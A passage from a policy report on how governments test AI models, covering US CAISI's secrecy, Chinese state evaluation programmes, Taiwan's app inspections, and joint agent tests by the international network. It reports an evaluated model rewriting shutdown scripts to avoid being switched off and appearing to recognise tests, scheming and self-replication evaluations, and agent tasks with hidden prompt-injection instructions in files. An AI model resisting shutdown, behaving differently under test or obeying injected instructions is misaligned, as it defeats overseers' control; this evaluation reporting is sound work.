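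CAISI has continued to release some figures on American models. Its July assessment of GLM-5.2 included ExploitBench scores for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both of which their developers had already announced. But since June the public has seen no CAISI report devoted to an American model and no results from the reviews under the new order.

Officials may be withholding results because the models are confidential rather than because they are American. All the Chinese models in the table are open-weight, so CAISI could test them without promising a company anything. The American models under review are confidential products that their developers lend to the government. Either reason would produce the same pattern, but a CAISI report on a new American open-weight model would help show which one applies.

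Either rule makes the public record lopsided. Foreign readers learn from the US government that Chinese models are easy to hijack or good at hacking, but they learn about the faults of new American models mainly from the companies that developed them. The gap also hurts American policy, because the House committees had to rely on Anthropic's own comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview.

### What needs to be secret

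The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. Secrecy is easy to defend for the test tasks. If the NSA's benchmark includes unpatched flaws, publishing it would reveal them to attackers. Secrecy also protects harmless tasks from contamination.

Whether to keep the threshold secret is harder to decide. If the exact score were public, a developer could tune a model to fall just below it, and a rival government would learn what American officials consider dangerous. But a developer that doesn't know the threshold can't plan a release around it. The order allows a compromise, because it lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate.

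Governments have some reasons to keep test results secret. A detailed account of how a model broke into a system could help criminals, and companies might be less willing to lend unreleased models if they expected bad publicity. A rival could also learn from a score what is technically possible. These reasons are weaker once a model is on sale, because anyone can then test it, and developers publish their own flattering scores. AISI published results from its evaluation of Mythos Preview without giving a method that readers could copy.

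Secrecy is hardest to justify for the rules of the review. Knowing how long officials may keep a model, or how they choose trusted partners, doesn't help anyone attack a computer. Confidential rules might make it easier to settle details with each company, but they also make it easier to treat companies differently. Protect Democracy argues that Congress can't oversee a scheme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that companies refused early access can't find out why. It also accuses the administration of punishing AI companies that restricted how the government could use their technology.

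Its complaint also makes a practical argument. Within about six weeks of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had published a 37-page report on it, and the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research had released their own analysis. Other developers could learn from both, but they couldn't find out whether the government's review tests for the same failure. If it doesn't, several companies may each assume somebody else is checking for it.

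The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests vehicles and publishes the data. The comparison suits results better than methods, because details of an AI test could help someone cause harm in a way that details of a crash test don't. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's outputs on "institutional faith" without evidence that others can verify. A government could partly meet that objection by publishing what it tested for, an outline of its findings and what the developer changed, while keeping the test tasks secret.

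### Three directors and $10 million

CAISI had little power to resist any of this. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run it, but Burns left within days. The Associated Press says Burns was fired, while MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns was asked to resign.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term, took over CAISI in late April and resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. The department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had been NIST's director for only three weeks, also became CAISI's acting head and was still doing both jobs in November.

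The centre therefore had three heads in about four months. In that time officials wrote the order, restricted Anthropic's models and designed the framework. A permanent director would have been in a better position to argue about publication, but might still have lost.

CAISI's $10 million a year is also a small sum for the work. At the rate Chilson described, developers would release 24 models a year. If CAISI reviewed all of them and did nothing else, it could spend about $420,000 on each, including salaries and computing. But it also has to assess Chinese models and write standards. Officials can split the reviews and their cost among agencies, but the order gave none of them new money.

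In autumn 2026 the administration renamed the centre again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The 2025 renaming had removed the word "safety". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, but it also refers to systems more capable than people at almost everything, which a centre of this size would struggle to test.

### Closer to the White House

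On October 12 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made.

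The plan formalised influence that had existed for months. According to a senior Commerce official, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre in about April, the month of the Mythos announcement. Cairncross may therefore already have had a say in running the centre when he helped stop its public reports in June. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This is probably the same arrangement, although the two accounts differ on how formal it is.

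There is a reasonable case for the move. The people who restricted Anthropic's models in June needed expert advice quickly, and a test result is of little use to them if it arrives late. Some observers told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, both of which it lacked as a small office inside a standards agency.

Critics fear that political officials could change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. They can point to May, when a telephone call from a former adviser was apparently enough to make the White House stop the testing order. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), published two weeks after the order, argued that the administration's cuts to agencies and its openness to outside interests undermined trust in its oversight. Rivalry with China adds another temptation,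 because an adviser whose job is to keep the United States ahead may not want to announce that the best American model is unsafe.

Britain also moved its institute, AISI, closer to the head of government in 2026, but AISI has continued to publish, including its directors' critical letter to the prime minister. Closeness to the White House therefore can't be the whole problem with the American reviews. Outsiders can compare AISI's public findings with what ministers say about them, but they can't do this with the American reviews because the findings and the rules are both secret.

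In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. An intelligence agency already set the threshold for review, so the intelligence services now had a leading role in both testing and policy. In September Trump had asked AI companies to join a voluntary safety pact and undertake "tremendous self-policing", but he did not explain how the government would check that they did. He has since commissioned a report on AI's risks from his council of science advisers.

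According to the most recent reports at the start of December 2026, CAISSI still had no permanent director and the framework was unpublished. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, saying instead that Trump would ensure continued American leadership in super intelligence.

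## China's state-linked evaluation programmes

Official testers in China mostly evaluate Chinese models, whereas CAISI's best-known reports cover foreign ones. The Chinese testers also tend to leave out product names, so the public may learn that a domestic product did badly but not which one.

No single Chinese body corresponds to CAISI or to Britain's AISI. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists regulators, ministries, the police, the state security service and the army among the bodies with a stake in AI risk, and concludes that Beijing still lacks a clearly empowered evaluator of frontier models. Four organisations matter most to the public record:

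| Body | Link to the state | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulator of the internet and AI | Registration of public chatbots |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank under the industry ministry | Safety tests and certificates |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Frontier-risk evaluations of Chinese and foreign models |
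| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Self-described counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes | Meetings and company pledges |

### The registration test

A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). A national standard that took effect on November 1, 2025 sets out how to test these chatbots. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the standard in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard has an explicit political purpose, since it is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

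The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values". These include inciting subversion and harming the national image, but also promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Another 12 cover commercial wrongs and violations of people's rights, such as infringing copyright or privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in services such as medical information.

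Evaluators draw random samples from three banks of questions:

| What the test measures | Smallest bank allowed | Smallest sample allowed | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers avoid all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses forbidden questions | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers permitted questions | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

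In the first test, people judge one sample of the model's answers, and software such as a keyword filter judges another. The model must reach 90% on both. The question bank must include at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums total 1,130, so whoever compiles the 2,000-question bank chooses what the other 870 questions cover.

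The third test stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses anything sensitive. Its questions must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, among other subjects, and the model can decline at most 15 out of 300. However, harming the national image is one of the 31 risks, so the model's answers must also avoid that. CAISI's political test marked models down for repeating the Communist Party's misleading claims, so an answer that it faulted could help a model pass the Chinese test.

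The questions are meant to provoke bad answers, so the 90% mark doesn't mean that a registered chatbot breaks the rules in one ordinary answer out of ten. But the standard sets only an overall mark, so a model could pass despite failing every question on one risk. If 50 questions in a bank of 2,000 covered that risk, a sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them, and a model that failed all 25 would lose only 2.5 percentage points.

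Companies can use the standard to assess their own services, and regulators and outside evaluators can use it as a reference. A company may therefore write the questions its own model has to pass. DeepSeek, Baidu and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei helped draft the standard, alongside universities, the national cyber emergency team and a police research institute. CSET's editors doubt that the state can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing fiercely and updating their models often.

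The standard's main purpose is to control content, although some of its rules are ordinary consumer protection. Companies must let users opt out of having what they type used for training, and let guardians limit how long a child uses the service. Companies must also check their models for backdoors, which CAISI has to look for in Chinese models. But none of the 31 risks in the standard concerns a model's ability to break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon.

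### Certificates and industrial standards

CAICT's tests are more like product certification. Chinese companies register their models, and CAICT tests them in June and July, then issues certificates and publicises the results, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter.

CAICT launched its safety benchmark in April 2024. In July 2025 it released results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, as part of its work on the security of models that write code. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. These companies were among China's most admired AI developers, so the results did little to promote Chinese AI. But CAICT anonymises most of its findings, which makes them less useful to buyers. For example, it reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful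 output rose by 200% under attacks designed to induce it.

In February 2026 CAICT added tests for deception, loss of control, misuse in dangerous fields, AI agents, and uses in industries such as energy and finance. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, notes in its newsletter AI Safety in China that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of this list. It is unclear when CAICT will run the rest and publish the results. The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on phones and other devices. These agents rarely produced harmful text, but many had trouble refusing unsafe tasks.

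The industry ministry's other project is a benchmark that one of its research centres began building in July 2026. According to Chen, the centre said existing frameworks couldn't meet complex safety needs and wanted a standard platform to help companies comply with the rules. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. The registration standard has the same numbers of risks and categories, and the centre helped draft it, so the ministry is probably building on the regulator's list. The ministry plans to add automated stress tests and jailbreaks.

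### A frontier-risk evaluation in Shanghai

Shanghai AI Laboratory's work is closest to AISI's. In July 2025 the lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* assessed 18 models, of which eight were Chinese (from DeepSeek and Alibaba), nine American (from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) and one French.

For each danger, the laboratory considers where people might deploy a model, who might cause harm with it and which ability would make that harm possible. A model that can write attack software, for instance, is a greater danger if a criminal group can run it with internet access. From this analysis the laboratory sets two thresholds, a red line for outcomes it considers intolerable and a yellow line for threats that could lead to them.

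The two lines create green, yellow and red zones. A developer can release a green model normally and keep monitoring it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend its development, deployment or both.

| Danger | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All models green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All models green |
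| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biology and chemistry | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

No Chinese or American model crossed a red line, but the laboratory found that newer models were gradually scoring lower on safety in cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion. It assigned no zone for collusion because that danger depends on more than the ability of a single model.

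The laboratory also measured general ability, and its results did not consistently favour the Chinese model. DeepSeek's R1-0528 tied with o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, at 86.7% on a mathematics contest and beat it by 2 points on general knowledge. But it trailed o4-mini by 11 points on tool-use tasks for AI assistants and by 15 on programming olympiad problems. CAISI found a similar pattern two months later.

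As in CAISI's comparison, any safeguards on the developers' servers could have made closed American models such as GPT-4o and Claude look safer, or less able to cause harm, than they were.

In February, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the evaluation under the same title, testing eight Chinese and five American models. To test cyberattack ability, they gave the models capture-the-flag challenges from Cybench, a benchmark CAISI had also used. The models quickly solved easy and moderately hard tasks but consistently failed those that needed long planning. That finding was out of date by April, when AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack.

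The update also tested remedies. One training method reduced opinion shifts by up to 62% when models faced persuasion. Reminding AI agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection against unsafe behaviour they had picked up from their own memories and tools.

The laboratory has some influence over official rules. Its director, Zhou Bowen, co-wrote the update and in March 2026 became chair of a new AI safety group within TC260, the committee that drafts China's main AI safety standards. One of the group's vice-chairs is from CAICT. But China still has no general requirement to run tests like these. ChinAI cites an interview in which Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, said that China doesn't require regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a model's faults) of frontier models. It relies mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

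### A voice in international rules

CnAISDA was launched in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes it as China's answer to the AI safety institutes founded abroad. In Chinese, it is called a research network, and its best-documented activities are meetings and pledges. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary on AI safety at China's main AI conference, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. Chinese companies also renewed their safety commitments under its name, although AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that DeepSeek was absent.

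A year later, China founded the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), an international body it had first proposed in 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* had predicted that such a body would replace CnAISDA as China's main organisation for AI safety work abroad. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports 29 founding members, all from what it calls the Global South, including Brazil, Indonesia and Russia. It describes WAICO as part of China's attempt to set the rules for AI. WAICO's early promises concern training and access to technology more than testing, so it isn't yet a rival to NAAIMES, the measurement network that Britain coordinates.

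Chinese officials and researchers want a say in testing. At the first meeting of TC260's new group, Zhou suggested that countries might recognise one another's evaluation results. This would avoid duplicate work and could help Chinese companies sell their models abroad with a Chinese certificate.

The World Internet Conference, a Chinese body with close ties to CAC, made a broader proposal in November 2026. Its report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), called for countries to coordinate their safety evaluations so that others can compare and review the evidence. It also assessed how prepared 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Most did better at setting up institutions than at technical testing, and fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Ó hÉigeartaigh works at Cambridge, and British and French organisations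 contributed, so the report was not purely a statement of Beijing's position.

### How American actions fed in

Catching up with the United States is a clear aim of China's wider AI policy, but that aim is hard to find in the testing documents. The stated reason for the registration standard is new security risks. Liu and colleagues gave four reasons for their update: more capable models, the spread of agents, better knowledge of the risks and the growing use of open-weight models.

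Foreign influence is best documented in testing methods. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested AI agents using Inspect, free software from Britain's AISI, and cited work by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the American evaluator METR. CnAISDA presents itself as a counterpart to foreign institutes. Chinese testers' borrowing from Britain and from American researchers may have had nothing to do with pressure from Washington.

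The evidence that CAISI's reports caused Chinese testing is weak. CAICT launched its benchmark 17 months before CAISI's DeepSeek report, and Shanghai AI Laboratory published its evaluation two months before the report. CAICT did add tests of agents five months after CAISI found DeepSeek's models easy to hijack, but only the dates suggest a link. Agent security was already a concern in the Chinese industry, and 13 companies signed commitments on it that same month.

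Chip controls may have affected how much testing Chinese companies can do. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, several people it spoke to argued that limits on computing power leave Chinese laboratories with fewer resources for evaluation. This is plausible, since testing uses computing power that could otherwise go to training. But Chinese companies have an obvious interest in the argument, and a company short of chips still chooses how to divide them between testing and training.

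Mythos has the clearest documented effect, though more on policy than on any particular test. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports on a September 13, 2026 article by China's state security minister, Chen Yixin. The minister wrote that American models such as Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information systems, and called for stronger AI security. The industry ministry had started its benchmark two months before that article and three months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Chen's newspaper report mentions the project alongside stricter oversight in the United States and Europe but doesn't say that either caused it.

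China's concern about losing control of AI predates Mythos. A safety framework released under CAC's guidance in September 2024 warned that future AI might copy itself and seek power. The September 2025 version made preventing loss of control a principle.

### Replies to the American assessments

Chinese officials have responded more to American accusations and threats than to American test scores. In July 2026, after Washington threatened to ban or sanction Chinese models over distillation, Beijing called the accusations baseless and the threats "technological bullying", according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). By September, it was warning of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to the headline of Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).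 In neither reply did Beijing say whether CAISI had measured DeepSeek or Kimi correctly.

A Chinese journal, 文化纵横, responded more directly to an American assessment, though the assessment came from the think tank CNAS, not the government. The journal translated the CNAS report on the dangers of Chinese AI. In an editorial note, republished by Huxiu as *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), it described the report as an American projection rather than objective fact, and argued that the supposed threats were a way to lobby the American government to hold China back. The note questions the report's motives but offers no competing measurements.

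Some Chinese research agrees with the Americans on substance. In November 2026 DeepSeek paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an outside evaluation of an updated V4 Pro. Concordia AI isn't a state body, although it and the laboratory jointly wrote the risk framework behind the Shanghai evaluation. Concordia AI agreed its fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no veto over the findings.

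Concordia AI compared V4 Pro with two other Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas tested. It was safer than its predecessor, but its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to it. It rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases without external safeguards, and in 12% with them. The model often seemed to recognise this kind of test, so these percentages may not show how it would behave in real use.

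No Chinese state body appears to publish a ranking of China and the United States or, as CAISI does, an estimate of the gap in months. Shanghai AI Laboratory scores individual models, and Qiao and colleagues tell readers not to treat their study of 24 countries as a ranking. State newspapers cite foreign estimates instead. China Daily reported the International AI Safety Report's finding that Chinese and other open-weight models had, in some cases, narrowed the gap with leading closed models to less than a year. China, which is behind on most measures, has little to gain from an official ranking, but its agencies may well keep private estimates.

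### Safety work or state policy?

There is good evidence that some of these programmes are serious safety work. Shanghai AI Laboratory studies dangers that have little to do with censorship, publishes its methods and sets a threshold at which developers should stop. CAICT has given poor ratings to products from leading Chinese companies. In guidelines issued in May 2026, CAC and other agencies told developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, stop and recover from improper behaviour. TC260's framework now sorts risks into five levels, the highest being "extremely serious", as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains.

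The evidence that testing serves state policy is equally good. The first group in the registration test protects the political system. The Asia Society found that regulators still focus more on content than on catastrophic misuse, and that leading laboratories generally treat safety as compliance. President Xi Jinping has said that AI should always remain under human control, which Chatham House interprets as control by Communist Party bodies such as CAC. WAICO also gives China a place to promote its own rules to countries that use its models.

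The two readings fit different programmes. CAC can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market, but its registration test doesn't cover the most serious dangers. The Shanghai laboratory evaluates models for those dangers but can't stop a release. According to a later Carnegie Endowment study (2025), TC260's framework isn't binding either, though it may indicate what future standards will contain. The first reading would be much stronger if CAC made tests for cyberattacks or loss of control a condition of registration.

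Outsiders can see only part of China's AI testing. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports on a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of them, and for just nine by the day of release. The companies may have run many more tests in private, and any that registered a public chatbot should have some results to show the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Foreign researchers can't tell how often models fail the registration test or what CAC does when they do. They know even less about what the army and the state security service test, and Qiao and colleagues left military AI out of their study.

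Foreign governments can partly make up for this secrecy by testing Chinese open-weight models themselves, as long as Chinese companies keep releasing the weights. Chatham House cites reports that Chinese officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models. China has since introduced new export controls on AI, but the newsletter AI Safety in China doesn't expect them to end open-weight releases.

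## Countries that test models they did not build

Most countries have no frontier developer, so their citizens, companies and ministries use models built in the United States or China. Japan Today's *Most high-performance AI models have been developed* quotes Tasuku Kashiwamura, a researcher at the Daiichi Life Research Institute, who says Japan relies almost entirely on foreign products for the advanced AI used in cyber defence. Such a country has little say in how the models are made, but it can test whether they are safe to buy and how they behave in its own language, which a foreign developer may hardly have checked.

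### Taiwan's inspections

Taiwan has a more pressing reason to test, because China claims it as Chinese territory and many Taiwanese use Chinese apps. In 2025 the National Security Bureau, Taiwan's main intelligence agency, inspected ten of them with the help of two criminal investigation agencies. It announced results for five ordinary apps in July and for five AI assistants in November.

For both groups, the inspectors used the digital ministry's security standard for mobile apps and checked 15 indicators, such as whether an app collected location data, took screenshots or demanded permissions it didn't need. *中製 APP 資安風險高*, a notice from Taiwan's national cybersecurity institute (國家資通安全研究院), explains that an app that reads the clipboard, for instance, can capture a credit card number the user has just copied. The figures below come from TVBS News' *Taiwan NSB* (2025) and the Taipei Times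 (2025).

| Ordinary app | Indicators violated, out of 15 | AI assistant | Indicators violated, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaohongshu | 15 | Tongyi (Alibaba) | 11 |
| Weibo | 13 | Doubao (ByteDance) | 10 |
| Douyin | 13 | Yuanbao (Tencent) | 10 |
| WeChat | 10 | Yiyan (Baidu) | 9 |
| Baidu Cloud | 9 | DeepSeek | 8 |

The AI assistants violated 9.6 indicators on average, and the ordinary apps violated 12. This part of the inspection therefore measured a risk of Chinese phone apps in general more than a risk specific to AI.

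The second part assessed the assistants' writing against ten indicators from Taiwan's Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Center. The assistants tended to take Beijing's side on Taiwan and the South China Sea, and they avoided words such as "democracy" and any mention of the Tiananmen Square massacre. They could easily produce inflammatory or defamatory text. The only finding close to a capability evaluation was the bureau's report that, under certain circumstances, the models could carry out remote code execution, which means running commands on somebody else's computer.

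CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights and did not test the app, while Taiwan inspected the apps that people install. Taiwan's results are therefore better evidence about privacy but weaker evidence about the models, because a filter on the company's servers may have caused some of the evasive answers.

The inspections also had no control group, since the bureau reported no results for American or Taiwanese apps, and many apps from other countries ask for a user's location. The content test also depends partly on politics. Describing Taiwan as currently governed from Beijing is a factual error, but "Taiwan is not a country" is a position in a dispute over status, on which many governments avoid stating a clear view. Hung Pu-chao, a scholar at Taiwan's Tunghai University, told the Taipei Times that the bias came from Chinese law rather than immature technology. That is plausible, given that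 China's registration test penalises answers that harm the national image.

Test scores don't seem to have decided which products Taiwan restricted. The government barred DeepSeek from official devices in February 2025. The Ministry of Digital Affairs based the restriction on 2019 principles about products that endanger national cybersecurity, and cited DeepSeek's Chinese origin and the risk of data leaving Taiwan. The bureau's inspection, published nine months later, supplied evidence for the existing policy, although DeepSeek had the fewest violations of the ten.

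Its later effect is unclear. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan warns of biases, data breach in Deepseek, other Chinese AI* (2025) reported that the other four assistants were not banned in the public sector. Four days later, Deputy Minister of Digital Affairs Isabel Hou said that all government agencies were prohibited from using Chinese AI applications, according to the Taipei Times. Hou may have been referring to the general principles of 2019, and the earlier report to bans on named products. When asked about a wider ban, Hou said it was an option to consider within the law.

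The Ministry of Digital Affairs tested four more Chinese apps in May 2026, including the map service Amap. The ministry's *高德地圖等4款中製App資安檢測* (2026) lists 15 revised checks, including whether the app sends data to servers in China. A Chinese company that keeps its servers in China will fail that check however carefully it treats the data, so the check mostly measures where a company is based. It still makes sense as a warning, since Chinese law can compel companies to hand over the data they hold.

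### Japan and the European Union

Japan connects testing with industrial policy. Its AI Safety Institute, founded in 2024, is part of an agency of the economy ministry, the successor to the ministry that ran the Fifth Generation project. Japan's AI law, passed in May 2025, is by its title a law to promote research, development and use of the technology. A safety institute serves that aim if showing companies how to check AI makes them more willing to adopt it.

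Security has since become more prominent. Japan began revising its national AI plan about six months after completing it, and Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that the June 2026 draft was written with models such as Claude Mythos in mind. The government wanted closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers. That October, the Japanese institute published its test of GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code, which fits a concern with security better than it fits industrial promotion.

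The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives it legal power over developers of general-purpose models sold in Europe, wherever those developers are based. The act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of such models must test them and reduce the risks. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand documents. If those are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself and require access, including to source code. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the act as passed, these enforcement powers began in August 2026.

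AISI has no powers equivalent to Europe's and depends on developers' goodwill. But those powers are strongest once a model is on the market, and a developer can avoid them by keeping the model out of Europe. A company might do this if Washington had told it to withhold a model.

The AI Office's legal power also doesn't give it expertise. In the joint tests described below, it ran evaluations that other institutes had designed. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classifies this role as "execution without design".

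### Three institutes, one model, different scores

The institutes formed a network in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding statement described the institutes as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. The ten members, which do not include Taiwan, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

Just before the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives these scores:

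| Benchmark | Singapore | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The mathematics scores differed because the institutes extracted answers from the model's output in different ways and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. They found this out by sharing code and reading one another's transcripts. If Singapore had worked alone, it could have published a score 6 points too low.

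The reading scores differed because the American testers asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining their instructions, while the other two institutes gave it basic ones. The American and British scores were 9.4 points apart, although each institute's stated margin of error was less than half a point. On most benchmarks, that difference is larger than the gap CAISI measured between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. CAISI tested both models itself, which removes part of the problem. But a reader who compared one government's score for a Chinese model with another's for an American model could mistake a difference in prompts for a difference between countries.

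### Testing agents in nine languages

The second joint exercise, in early 2025, tested chatbots' safeguards in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, even in widely used languages such as Mandarin and Japanese.

The third exercise, in July 2025, was the network's largest. Nine members, not including the United States, tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands of work, one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other led by Britain on hacking.

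For the first strand, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Each agent had simulated tools, such as email, so that it could do no real harm. The tasks were of three types:

- The user asks for something harmful, such as another person's chat history. The agent passes only if it refuses.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page contains a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The agent passes if the hidden instruction fails.
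- The user asks for something harmless that is easy to do unsafely, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contains a password. The agent passes if it leaves out the password or asks what to do.

Singapore tested two unnamed agents on the tasks. People who knew each language marked the results, as did two other language models. The larger agent, a closed model, passed an average of 46% of tasks across the languages, and the smaller, an open-weight model, passed 23%.

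These figures count both dangerous behaviour and incompetence, because an agent could also fail a harmless task by using a tool badly. Both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian testers thought this was because the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

The judges disagreed with the human markers in 15% to 41% of cases about whether an agent had passed, depending on the judge and the language. Sometimes an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask for more details. The human markers failed it for partly complying, while some of the judges passed it because it hadn't finished. The judges were usually more lenient than the human markers, although in Mandarin both were stricter.

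People also disagreed with one another, for example about whether an agent should send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The larger agent's English baseline varied as well, with a pass rate of 57% in the Canadian chapter and 60% in the French chapter, possibly because the chapters differ in how they treat tasks that could not be marked.

Automated judges and people disagreed most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A government that relied on automated scoring in those languages could seriously misjudge a model, and a wealthy foreign institute might not notice the error. This is a good reason for Kenya to take part, and for India, which isn't a member, to do its own tests.

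In the hacking strand, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open models on puzzles from Cybench and another public benchmark. They used software that CAISI had written for Cybench, although the United States did not take part. Doubling the limit on the text a model could use, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, made almost no difference. AISI later found that such limits matter for stronger models, so the earlier result looks specific to weak ones. The testers also found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's, so some of the measured weakness may have come from the test.

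### Who did what

Adan and colleagues examined each member's part in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, translated material and marked answers, but the published records don't show it running a model in any of the three. They don't show Canada running one either, so money alone doesn't explain the division of work. The records also don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

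The researchers call it a "control gap" when a country can contribute tasks and staff but cannot repeat the test, change the scoring or continue after the project ends. They recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part of the work. That would cost more and take longer, but a government that has only graded someone else's output is poorly prepared to test the next model by itself.

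### The new name and the move to pairs

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the removal of the word "safety", which Britain and the United States had already dropped from the names of their own institutes that year.

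According to the AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network's stated reason was that it had refocused on the science behind evaluation. The UK government added that public trust in AI was vital to its adoption. The government's announcement quoted only British officials, including Adam Beaumont, then AISI's interim director, who said that AI was spreading globally and "our approach to evaluating them has to be global too".

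The new name describes the joint exercises fairly well, since all three focused more on method than on results. It also suits governments that want to promote AI without suggesting that it is dangerous. But the earlier exercises tested for fraud, crime and hacking, and a network devoted to measurement has less obvious reason to choose those subjects.

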